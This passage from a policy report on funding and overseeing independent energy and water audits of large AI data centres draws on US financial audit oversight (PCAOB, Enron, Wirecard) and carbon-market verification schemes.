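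Insurers could also pay auditors. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the inspection companies known as TÜV (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). An insurer loses money if its inspector misses a crack in a boiler, so it has reason to want an honest report. The same would apply to fire safety at a data centre, and perhaps to theft. It wouldn't apply to water use, because no insurer pays out when a site uses too much.

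Brundage and colleagues list insurers, industry levies, pools run by regulators and payments from business customers as alternatives to payment by the auditee. They don't recommend any yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work. That caution is reasonable for AI audits, but energy and water audits are much more like pollution audits, so the Gujarat results are a good enough reason to try a pool with random assignment for them.

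### Comparing the options for data centres

| Option | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses and pays | The audit fee; almost nothing for the regulator | Auditors compete by being cheap and lenient |
| Levy on all operators | Staff to collect and manage the money | If operators still choose their auditors, leniency still wins contracts |
| Regulator assigns the auditor | Staff to match auditors' skills to sites and check for conflicts of interest | There are too few auditors to choose from, or the regulator sends an unsuitable one |
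| Compulsory rotation | Each new auditor has to learn the site | The operator picks a lenient successor |
| Several auditors with equal access | At least twice the fees, and more people who could leak secrets | The operator picks two lenient firms, or one firm copies the other |

A levy works best together with assignment, because the levy removes the operator's control over payment but not over who gets the work. The regulator should set the fee in advance, because an assigned auditor free to set its own price might demand extra money in return for a good report. Operators should also need the regulator's consent to dismiss an auditor, which the platform X did not need under the Digital Services Act.

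Since a large AI site takes time to understand, the regulator could assign each auditor for three years and then draw again. If learning a site takes three weeks, yearly assignments to new auditors would require nine weeks of learning over three years, compared with three weeks for a single three-year assignment. Auditors would still rotate, and the operator would not choose the successor.

For energy and water audits, sending two auditors to every site would usually waste money, because back-checking one site in five costs much less. A second auditor makes more sense when the work calls for judgement and no simple measurement can settle a disagreement. A regulator could send two teams to the few sites that can train the most advanced models and have them write their reports separately. If there aren't enough qualified firms, it should use its own inspectors.

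### A levy for 40 sites

Suppose a country has 40 large AI sites with a total capacity of 4,000 megawatts. Each needs one energy and water audit a year, at an assumed price of $250,000. The audits would cost $10 million a year, or $2,500 per megawatt.

| Number of sites | Capacity of each | Levy per site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 MW | $100,000 | $3 million |
| 8 | 200 MW | $500,000 | $4 million |
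| 2 | 600 MW | $1.5 million | $3 million |

Back-checks at eight of the sites, at $50,000 each, would add $400,000 and raise the levy to $2,600 per megawatt. A site that draws one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which cost about $526,000 at $60 each. The levy would therefore add about 0.5% to an operator's electricity bill.

The owner of a 600-megawatt site would probably complain that its fee was enough to pay for six audits when it received only one. The regulator could raise half the money through a flat fee of $125,000 per site and the rest at $1,250 per megawatt. The largest sites would then pay $875,000 each, and the smallest $175,000. These fees may also be closer to the real cost of the audits, since a site fifteen times as large doesn't take fifteen times as long to audit.

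Payment has to be compulsory. If one of the 600-megawatt sites refused to pay its share of the original $10 million, the others would have to pay about $2,940 per megawatt, or 18% more. A company that owned both of the largest sites would supply 30% of the money, and if the pool were voluntary, it could threaten to leave unless it got gentler auditors. A compulsory fee already funds the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, although it pays for oversight and not for the audits.

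Operators would also have a reason to understate their capacity. The regulator could base the levy on the size of the grid connection plus any generators on site, and check the connection size with the grid company. At Abilene, it could bill Crusoe, which could then pass on to Oracle whatever share their contracts allow.

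## How oversight of financial auditors has worked

The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, whereas the auditors of listed companies in the United States have been subject to checks since 1977. Other audit firms did the checking at first. Congress gave the job to a public board in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. Politicians have argued for much of 2025 and 2026 about whether to keep that board.

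A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they follow accounting rules. US companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publish audited accounts every year.

### Peer review and Enron

Under the old system, the accountants' professional association required audit firms with listed clients to undergo a peer review every three years, in which another firm looked at their quality controls and a sample of their audit files. The firm under review could choose its reviewer, and the biggest firms usually reviewed one another. The Public Oversight Board oversaw the programme, but the audit firms funded the board and it had no power to punish them. When the board planned special reviews of the firms' independence in 2000, the association refused to pay for them.

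None of the largest firms failed a peer review. A firm that failed a competitor could expect a harsh review in return. The same risk exists when accreditation bodies evaluate one another.

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, used partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits since 1997 by $586 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean peer review.

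The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, could punish an auditor after a scandal. In June 2001, Andersen paid the SEC $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a client that had overstated its profits. But nobody with legal powers regularly inspected audit files before companies got into trouble.

Andersen's staff had also shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing was left of a firm that had employed about 85,000 people. The prosecution had removed one of the five largest audit firms from the market, whereas the earlier fine had changed little.

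### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put in its place

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after another Andersen client, WorldCom, had admitted to false accounts. The Act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It required a committee of directors independent of the company's managers to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. The SEC (2026) describes the board's work as registering and inspecting audit firms, setting auditing standards and taking disciplinary action.

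Registration matters because a firm without it may not audit a listed company. California's register of AI auditors will have a similar effect from 2029, but nobody will routinely inspect the firms on it. The PCAOB must inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. In 2024 its inspectors visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). An inspection goes roughly like this:

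1. Inspectors choose which of the firm's audits to review. They pick some because they look risky and others at random or by similar methods.
2. They read the auditors' working papers on selected subjects, such as revenue, and interview the team.
3. If they still see a problem after talking to the firm, they describe it in a "comment form", and the firm replies in writing.
4. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. Once the report is final, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings.
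5. The PCAOB publishes the report. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes them within a year.

The inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, without redoing the company's bookkeeping. This works only if auditors must document their work and hand over the documents. A data-centre regulator would need the same right to see the auditor's meter readings, photographs and calculations.

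An audit firm also must not be able to find out in advance which files inspectors will review. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of its audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB staff who had joined the firm. Some of its partners then reworked the files. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and cheating on staff training tests.

The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing and revoke a firm's registration. Its largest fine so far was $25 million, against KPMG's Dutch firm in 2024, for widespread cheating in training tests. Sometimes the SEC acts instead. In May 2024 it shut down B F Borgers's work for listed companies, alleging failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings. B F Borgers audited so many small companies that it qualified for yearly PCAOB inspections, including one in 2023, but these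 were evidently not enough to stop the alleged failures.

#### Who pays for the board and who controls it

Listed companies and stockbrokers pay a compulsory fee to fund the PCAOB. Of the $306.0 million due in 2026, companies owed $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to the SEC (2026). Companies pay in proportion to their market value, so one that made up 0.1% of the total market value would owe about $280,000. Audit firms don't pay this fee, so they can't threaten to withhold it, as they did with funding for the old panel's special reviews.

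Although the fee makes the PCAOB independent of the auditors, the board still depends on whoever runs the SEC. The SEC can put pressure on the board because it appoints and removes the members and approves the auditing standards and annual budget (Ho, *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*).

### What inspectors have found

The usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Clients of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

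| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The figures for all firms come from the 2024 update and the PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2022 Inspection Observations* (2023). Those for 2022 and 2024 are estimates because some reports weren't final. The Big Four figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the 2025 figure comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

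The average deficiency rates hide large differences between firms. In 2024, rates at the six largest US firms ranged from 14% at Deloitte to 60% at BDO, and the rate was an estimated 61% at the firms outside the big international networks that the PCAOB inspects only every three years. For 2025, Ho and Flook report deficiencies in 10 of 29 audits at BDO and 9 of 27 at Grant Thornton. With the Big Four included, the rate for the six largest firms was about 12.5%, down from 26% the year before. Auditors of stockbrokers do much worse. The PCAOB inspects them under a separate programme and found faults in 66% of the audits it selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

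Nobody has firmly established why the rates rose and fell. Some firms blamed the earlier rise on staff turnover, inexperienced auditors and remote work during the pandemic. The PCAOB attributed the improvement in 2024 to more on-site work, better training and closer supervision. These explanations are plausible, but they come from talking to firms rather than testing one cause against another.

#### Why these are not error rates for all audits

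A firm's overall deficiency rate depends partly on how inspectors choose which audits to review. In 2022 they expected to report Part I.A deficiencies in 42% of the audits they chose for risk at the annually inspected firms, but in only 26% of those they chose at random. If they reviewed 50 audits at a firm with those rates, choosing 40 for risk and 10 at random would give a combined rate of about 39%. Choosing 25 of each would give 34%, even though the firm's auditors had done the same work.

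The figure for randomly selected audits is the better guide to ordinary audits at these firms, but inspectors read only parts of each file and can miss problems elsewhere. The figure also excludes smaller firms, where deficiencies are more common. Those firms strongly influence the average for all firms, because the six largest accounted for only 312 of the roughly 800 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2024, although the Big Four alone audit most of the market by value.

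A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. An auditor who approves a PUE figure without looking at the meters has done a bad audit even if the figure is correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that inspection reports aren't meant as a full assessment of a firm. The Center represents audit firms, which benefit when readers take the reports less seriously, but it is right on this point.

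#### Are the 2025 results too good?

The fall to 8% has made some people suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that random variation had only about a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing a fall this large. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The PCAOB also did not publish a study of the improvement, although it had published one the year before.

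The article also cites the dates on the reports as a clue. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks. The board might have spent that time removing findings that its inspectors wanted to publish, or the SEC might have overturned some. Both explanations are speculation, as the article acknowledges, and outsiders can't check them because the law keeps draft reports and firms' challenges secret.

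The new board members probably did not invent the whole improvement, although they could have added to it. The main evidence is that the PCAOB's acting chair had already reported improved preliminary results for the six largest firms during 2025, before the new members arrived in early 2026. EY also told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

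Publishing how many findings inspectors proposed and how many were kept would settle much of this without revealing any client's secrets. A data-centre regulator should publish both numbers from the start.

### Did inspections improve audits?

A lower deficiency rate might mean that auditors have improved, that inspectors have become more lenient, or that auditors have learned which papers inspectors like to see. Researchers have therefore looked for effects outside the PCAOB's own reports.

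DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, studied audit firms with fewer than 100 listed clients. More than 600 of these firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left tended to have worse records than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive. This suggests that the prospect of inspection drove out some weak auditors. But the Act changed many things at once, and some firms may have left because registration wasn't worth the trouble for one or two clients.

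Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured investors' trust by how strongly share prices reacted to unexpected profits and losses. The reaction was stronger once public oversight of auditors had begun, so investors apparently found the figures more believable, though they could have been mistaken. The oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, which let the researchers compare companies that already had it with others that didn't. This makes it harder to explain the result by something that happened to the whole market.

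A third study, *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016), compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that refused it access. All of them audited foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a company might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that block inspectors probably differ in other ways, but auditors seem to work more carefully when they might be inspected.

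None of these studies is a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat. Together they provide reasonable evidence that public inspection helps, but much less evidence about how often to inspect or how many files to review.

### Wirecard and the panel that relied on cooperation

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, joined Germany's main share index in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion in cash, supposedly held in the Philippines, probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency three days later. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about ten years.

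From 2005, Germany checked listed companies' accounts in two stages. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined them first, and companies could choose whether to cooperate. The public regulator, BaFin, could take over if a company refused to cooperate or rejected the panel's findings, or if there were serious doubts about the panel's work. This kept costs low and worked well enough with companies that had made honest mistakes.

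After the Financial Times reported allegations of fraud in early 2019, BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard. The panel had a small staff and couldn't search offices, seize documents or compel banks to answer questions. Wirecard never openly refused to cooperate, so the case stayed with the panel, which had not finished its examination when the company collapsed 16 months later. Under this procedure, a dishonest company could easily avoid the stronger regulator by appearing to cooperate.

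BaFin had made things worse by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists who had exposed the company. A public body with more power might therefore also have failed. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, criticised both BaFin and the panel in November 2020.

A 2021 law ended the two-stage system, and BaFin took over the panel's task at the start of 2022. BaFin can now demand information from a company, its auditors and others such as banks. It can also search premises with a court's permission and announce that it is investigating. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

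Wirecard's auditor, EY, might have exposed the company's fraud much earlier with a simple check. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY had gone three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held Wirecard's money, and had relied on papers from a trustee and the company. A data-centre auditor makes the same mistake if it accepts the operator's copies of electricity bills. It should get the figures directly from the grid company, and the law should require the grid company to provide them.

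### The attempts to abolish or shrink the PCAOB

A White House budget proposal several years ago would have merged the PCAOB into the SEC from 2022, with projected savings of up to $580 million by 2030, according to Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have moved the board's duties to the SEC within a year. The Senate's adviser on procedure objected to including this in a budget bill, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* reports, and the final law left the board in place.

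The SEC has since used its control over appointments and the budget to change the PCAOB. PCAOB chair Erica Williams left in July 2025 at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025). In January 2026 the SEC appointed four of the board's five members, including a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY. It also cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million. Canadian Accountant reports a staff reduction of about 5%.

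#### The arguments

Atkins regards the fee as a tax on public companies and wants the PCAOB to show that its work is worth the burden. In *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026), he also complains that the PCAOB had no long-term plan to justify its growth. He has said that the SEC could take over the PCAOB's work with enough money and staff (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025).

Supporters of the board reply that its only job is to oversee auditors, while the SEC has many other jobs and might neglect this one. They also argue that rebuilding the inspection programme inside the SEC would take years, as Thomson Reuters' *Chair Atkins* reports. Williams warns that abolishing the board would put investors at significant risk (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*).

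Funding is probably the most important point. The House text would have ended the compulsory fee, so the SEC would have had to pay for inspections from its own budget. Atkins told Congress that the SEC had asked for an extra $100 million in case it had to take over. The PCAOB was spending about $400 million a year. A merger would save some of that, but a quarter of the money seems unlikely to pay for the same inspections.

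The case for moving enforcement to the SEC is better. The PCAOB must keep its disciplinary cases secret until they are settled or decided, and the SEC's chief accountant says firms drag them out for this reason, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). The SEC doesn't have this restriction and has been hiring a specialist group to pursue misconduct by auditors. Congress could instead remove the secrecy rule.

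#### Where things stand

In late November 2026 the PCAOB still existed and had kept its legal functions. It had approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and another reduced budget, $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still had to clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% below the 2025 budget. In August the board announced that it would close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

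The change to inspections could matter more than any of this. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. A well-designed system can improve thousands of audits, while inspectors can open only a few hundred files. But a firm can have excellent procedures that its staff ignore, and inspectors find that out by opening files. A company certified for energy management can likewise have good procedures that its staff ignore.

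In June the board also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It seems unwise to rely more on firms' systems while removing an outside check on them.

The SEC may also reduce auditing. Under a May 2026 proposal, about 80% of public companies would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls, according to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*.

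### What data centres can copy and what they lack

Public inspectors should review finished audits of data centres, because accreditation and peer review give auditors little reason to expect anyone to reopen their work. The inspectors need to choose files without warning and have the legal power to obtain the working papers. They should also report random and risk-based checks separately.

In a small country, the resulting percentages would be imprecise because inspectors would recheck so few audits. The Big Four's rate for 2025 is based on 256 audits. If a country has 40 large AI sites and inspectors recheck eight of their audits at random each year, finding two bad ones would give a rate of 25%, but the true number of bad audits among the 40 could plausibly be anything from 2 to 24. The regulator would do better to publish what went wrong in each case and combine several years of results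 before claiming a trend.

The fee is also worth copying, with more protection than the PCAOB has. A law could fix the rate per megawatt for five years, so that an unfriendly ministry couldn't cut the budget every year. It could also specify the grounds on which the government may dismiss board members, although constitutional law limits such protection in some countries, including the United States.

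Other parts of the financial system would be harder to reproduce. US listed companies generally keep their accounts under one set of rules, GAAP, and many foreign ones use international standards. An inspector checking whether an auditor tested revenue properly can consult thousands of pages on what counts as revenue. Data centres have a standard for measuring PUE, though people still disagree about details such as reused heat. There is no comparable set of rules for measuring the computing that went into an AI model, covering utilisation, idle chips or work that a customer spread over several sites. Without such rules, an inspector could find that an auditor had used an odd method but would struggle to show that it was wrong.

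Finance also has more auditors to choose from, though only a few firms can audit the largest companies. After Andersen's collapse, regulators had good reason to avoid destroying another large firm. A country with three qualified auditors of AI sites would find it even harder to ban one, so it would need penalties between a warning and a ban, such as Germany's two-year bar on EY taking new clients.

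The biggest difference is that a company that can't produce acceptable audited accounts can lose its stock exchange listing, which makes its shares much harder to sell. For years China didn't let the PCAOB properly inspect audit firms on its territory. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove companies from US exchanges if the PCAOB couldn't inspect their auditors for three years in a row, and it later shortened the period to two. The threat worked, and China allowed the inspections in 2022. In its first published results from China, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had inspected.

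A data centre doesn't need a stock exchange listing to operate. If its auditor refuses to sign, or an inspector finds the audit was worthless, the computers keep running and the customers may never hear about it. To give audits the force they have for listed companies, a government would have to make an acceptable audit a condition of something the site needs, such as its electricity connection or operating permit.

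## How oversight of environmental auditors has worked

Some environmental laws already make an audit a condition of something the operator needs. In the EU Emissions Trading System, a power plant must pay for the carbon dioxide it emits, and an outside verifier must check the amount every year. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) and the private market in carbon credits use similar verifiers, sometimes from the same firms, to check how much pollution a project has prevented. The EU system seems to have worked much better, even though companies in all three systems usually choose and pay their own verifiers.

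| | EU Emissions Trading System | Clean Development Mechanism | Voluntary carbon markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the verifier | A national accreditation body | The scheme's own board | A private registry, which may also require accreditation |
| What the verifier checks | Emissions that happened | Emissions that a project avoided | Emissions avoided or carbon removed |
| What can happen after a bad report | The state rejects it and can fine the operator | The board refuses credits or suspends the verifier | The registry refuses credits or suspends the verifier |

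### The EU's yearly cycle

The EU issues a limited number of allowances, each of which covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Companies can trade them. In 2024 the system covered 8,704 power plants, factories and similar sites, known as installations, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025). Their year goes like this:

1. **Monitoring plan.** Before the year starts, the operator describes its fuels, meters and calculations, and a government authority approves the plan.
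2. **Measurement.** The operator follows the plan from January to December.
3. **Verified report.** An accredited verifier checks the total, and the operator submits it by 31 March.
4. **Surrender.** By 30 September, the operator hands over one allowance for every tonne. The European Commission (2025) gives the same two dates for shipping companies, which joined the system in 2024.
5. **Penalty.** An operator that hands over too few pays a fine for each missing tonne and still owes the allowances.

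Suppose a data centre burns a million megawatt-hours of gas a year in its own turbines. At 0.2 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it emits 200,000 tonnes. If its gas meter missed 10% of the fuel, the site would surrender 20,000 too few allowances, which at €75 each would save it €1.5 million. The verifier can catch this by comparing the meter readings with the gas supplier's records.

The system already covers some data centres, because it includes sites whose equipment can burn fuel at a combined rate of more than 20 megawatts. Countries may exempt back-up generators that run for no more than 300 hours a year. The power station, not the data centre, reports emissions from grid electricity.

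The European Union's rules (2025) require verifiers to meet both general auditing standards and extra requirements written for this system. The accreditation bodies' shared guidance, European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022), also sets rules for watching verifiers at work and reviewing their files. A verifier accredited in one country can work in another, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires national bodies to share information about sanctions. Otherwise, a firm suspended in Romania could keep working in Bulgaria without anyone there knowing.

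#### What the compliance figures show

Almost every operator surrenders enough allowances. In 2024, nine countries fined 31 installations (about 0.4% of the total) and six countries fined 11 of the 393 aircraft operators for surrendering too few. But these figures don't prove that the reported emissions were correct, because a plant that understated its emissions could still surrender as many allowances as its report required.

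Governments also check the reports themselves. Fourteen authorities said they analysed every report in detail, while Sweden analysed just 5%. The European Commission counted 37 installation reports that authorities rejected after a verifier had examined them. France rejected 30 of these, although it analysed only 30% of its reports in detail, while the fourteen authorities rejected only six between them. France's high count seems more likely to reflect stricter officials or a different way of counting rejections than unusually careless verifiers.

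Accreditation bodies rarely impose their harshest sanctions. In 2024 they had accredited 94 verifiers for installations. They suspended one verifier, reduced the scope of two accreditations and withdrew none. All 45 complaints about verifiers came from four countries. The lack of complaints elsewhere may mean that verifiers there gave no cause for complaint, or that people did not report problems.

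In 2015 the European Court of Auditors reported significant weaknesses in how countries had run these controls between 2008 and 2012. The system's most expensive scandal was a tax fraud that didn't involve verifiers. Criminals traded allowances across borders to steal value-added tax, and Europol estimated the loss at about €5 billion.

The Commission's figures include no random back-checks like those in Gujarat, so they can't show how many emissions reports are wrong. The EU evidently trusts the model, since it drew on the same standards for its 2025 rules for verifiers under the carbon border levy, which charges importers for the emissions from making certain goods (EUR-Lex).

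### Why the UN suspended its verifiers

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), rich countries could meet part of their targets in the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, by paying for projects to cut emissions in poorer countries. A project earned one credit for each tonne of emissions it was supposed to have avoided. A verifier first judged whether the project qualified and later checked its results.

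A decision published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, shows that the CDM's Executive Board accredited the verifiers and the countries in the treaty then formally designated them. The board also ruled on the projects, so it could see the verifiers' work much more often than an ordinary accreditation body can.

In November 2008 the board suspended Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the leading verifier, after a spot check at its headquarters. According to Holliday's *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*, DNV said the check had found five breaches of procedure. *Offset disarray* (2008), which quotes a report in Nature News, mentions problems with DNV's internal audits and an employee who verified projects without the proper qualifications. The board suspended SGS UK in September 2009, reportedly because SGS couldn't show that its staff were qualified and had vetted projects properly.

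On 26 March 2010 the board suspended a third large firm, TÜV SÜD. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* gives two reasons. TÜV SÜD had approved some projects despite its own doubts about whether they qualified, which made the board question whether the firm could resist "undue pressure". It had also accepted three months' work experience in a technical area as enough to make someone competent. On the same day, the board partly suspended a Korean verifier, KEMCO, for reasons that included its employees' qualifications.

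DNV and SGS had both returned from suspension by March 2010, according to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*. TÜV SÜD had six months to fix its problems or lose its accreditation, and it later returned too.

A suspended firm could still do some work. TÜV SÜD, for example, could continue under existing contracts and answer questions about requests it had already submitted, but it couldn't submit new projects or new requests for credits. A suspended verifier's customers could still face long delays through no fault of their own, and the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) includes a proposal to protect them. A data-centre regulator should decide in advance how to protect a suspended auditor's clients, because it will hesitate to suspend an auditor if that leaves innocent operators without a valid audit.

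It isn't clear that suspensions improved the verifiers' work. *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010), produced for the environmental group WWF, graded the verifiers on how well they met the board's requirements. Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* describes an update in which the best firm got a D, the worst got an F and all the others got an E+. SGS's score had risen since the previous year, but DNV's had fallen.

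### Claims that no auditor could test

Most disagreements between the board and its verifiers were about additionality. A project is additional if it would not have gone ahead without the money from credits. If a company would have built a wind farm anyway, paying for it through credits doesn't reduce emissions, and the buyer of those credits can go on polluting.

Many credited projects seem to have failed this test. In a 2016 study for the European Commission, the Öko-Institut judged that 85% of the CDM projects it covered were unlikely to deliver reductions that were both additional and not overstated. Calel and colleagues later estimated that at least 52% of the credits for the Indian wind farms they studied went to projects that developers would have built anyway. In China, auditors approved large wind and hydropower projects that often already had state-backed finance, according to Transparency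 International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025).

Research on credits from several schemes has reached similar conclusions. An analysis in Nature Communications, cited by Drilled, found that less than 16% of the credits issued to the projects it investigated represented real reductions. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) argue in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* that many popular types of credit have quality problems that no reform can solve.

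Better auditors could have prevented only some of this. Suppose a wind farm's owner claims that it generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and replaces coal power that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and so asks for 90,000 credits. If the meter shows only 95,000 megawatt-hours and the verifier never reads it, the project gets 4,500 credits too many. Training or back-checks could fix this kind of poor auditing.

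But if the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, the project should receive no credits. The developer might forecast that the project will earn 7% a year without credits and 9% with them, while investors demand 8%. If the forecast assumed a slightly higher electricity price, the return without credits would exceed 8% and the project would no longer qualify. A verifier can reject an absurd price but can't prove which of several reasonable prices is right, because nobody can observe what investors would have done without the credits.

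The question TÜV SÜD faced was hard to answer, but it also approved projects that its own staff doubted and that a stricter firm would have refused to approve.

Paying for a quantity can also create bad incentives, even when the quantity is easy to measure. The CDM gave credits to refrigerant factories for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. Factories could measure accurately how much they destroyed, but the credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and researchers found signs that some factories had produced extra HFC-23 to earn more credits. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

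Data-centre companies make similar claims. An operator might say that its efficient site avoided 50,000 tonnes of emissions compared with the older site its customers would otherwise have used, or that a wind farm exists only because of its purchase contract. An auditor can check the site's electricity use and read the contract, but not establish where the customers would have gone or whether someone else would have bought the power. A scheme owner should keep such claims out of the certificate, however good its auditors are.

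### Private registries and their auditors

Companies also buy carbon credits voluntarily, for example to call themselves carbon neutral. Private registries write the rules for these credits and issue credits under them, and project developers hire auditors from the registry's approved list. The largest registry, Verra, has issued more than 1.3 billion credits. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* explains that its auditors must also be accredited by a member of the International Accreditation Forum, which has since become part of Global ACI.

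Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, challenged this system in 2025. They looked at 95 Verra projects already known to have received far too many credits. They report in *Caveat emptor* (REDD-Monitor) that these projects had gone through 305 audits, and that 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had done at least one.

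They argue that over-crediting is therefore not caused by just a few bad firms. Auditors have a financial reason to please developers, and research suggests that people also interpret evidence in their client's favour without noticing. In an interview in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles describes an experiment that tried to reduce this bias by making auditors explain their reasoning to a small board, but the bias got worse. A data-centre regulator shouldn't assume that interviewing the auditor can replace a second measurement.

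Auditors of carbon projects make many judgements that the bias can affect. Giles counted more than 100 in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe, received up to 30 times the credits it should have received. Four auditors had approved it, and Giles says all four are still working.

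#### Verra's reply

Verra objects that the researchers picked projects they already knew to be bad and blamed auditors for other people's failures. For example, some of the 95 were cookstove projects whose developer had accused its former chief executive of fraud. Verra adds that only four auditors were responsible for most of the faulty approvals. It suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects and began scoring auditors in 2024, and its staff review every audit. Verra also asks who would pay if not the party seeking certification, which it says is the normal arrangement.

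Giles and Coglianese reply that they never claimed the 95 projects were typical. They also note that Verra's income rises with the number of credits it issues, so it has little reason to be tough on auditors. They think better oversight wouldn't be enough, because an auditor that rejected most of a project's credits would probably never find another client.

Verra's objection about the number of auditors is reasonable. If the 305 audits had been spread evenly over 33 firms, each would have done about nine, so even a good firm with many clients could easily have approved at least one bad project. To show that the problem affects most auditors, the researchers would need to compare each firm's bad approvals with all its approvals. Verra could settle much of this question by publishing its scores for each auditor.

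But Verra's defence of developer payment is weak, because the Gujarat experiment showed that the practice isn't safe just because other industries use it. Drilled reports that a smaller registry, Isometric, instead chooses and pays the auditors itself and gets its money from the buyers of credits. This removes the developer's control, although buyers may also prefer a large supply of cheap credits. Giles sees Isometric's model more as an admission by insiders that the conflict of interest is real than as a solution.

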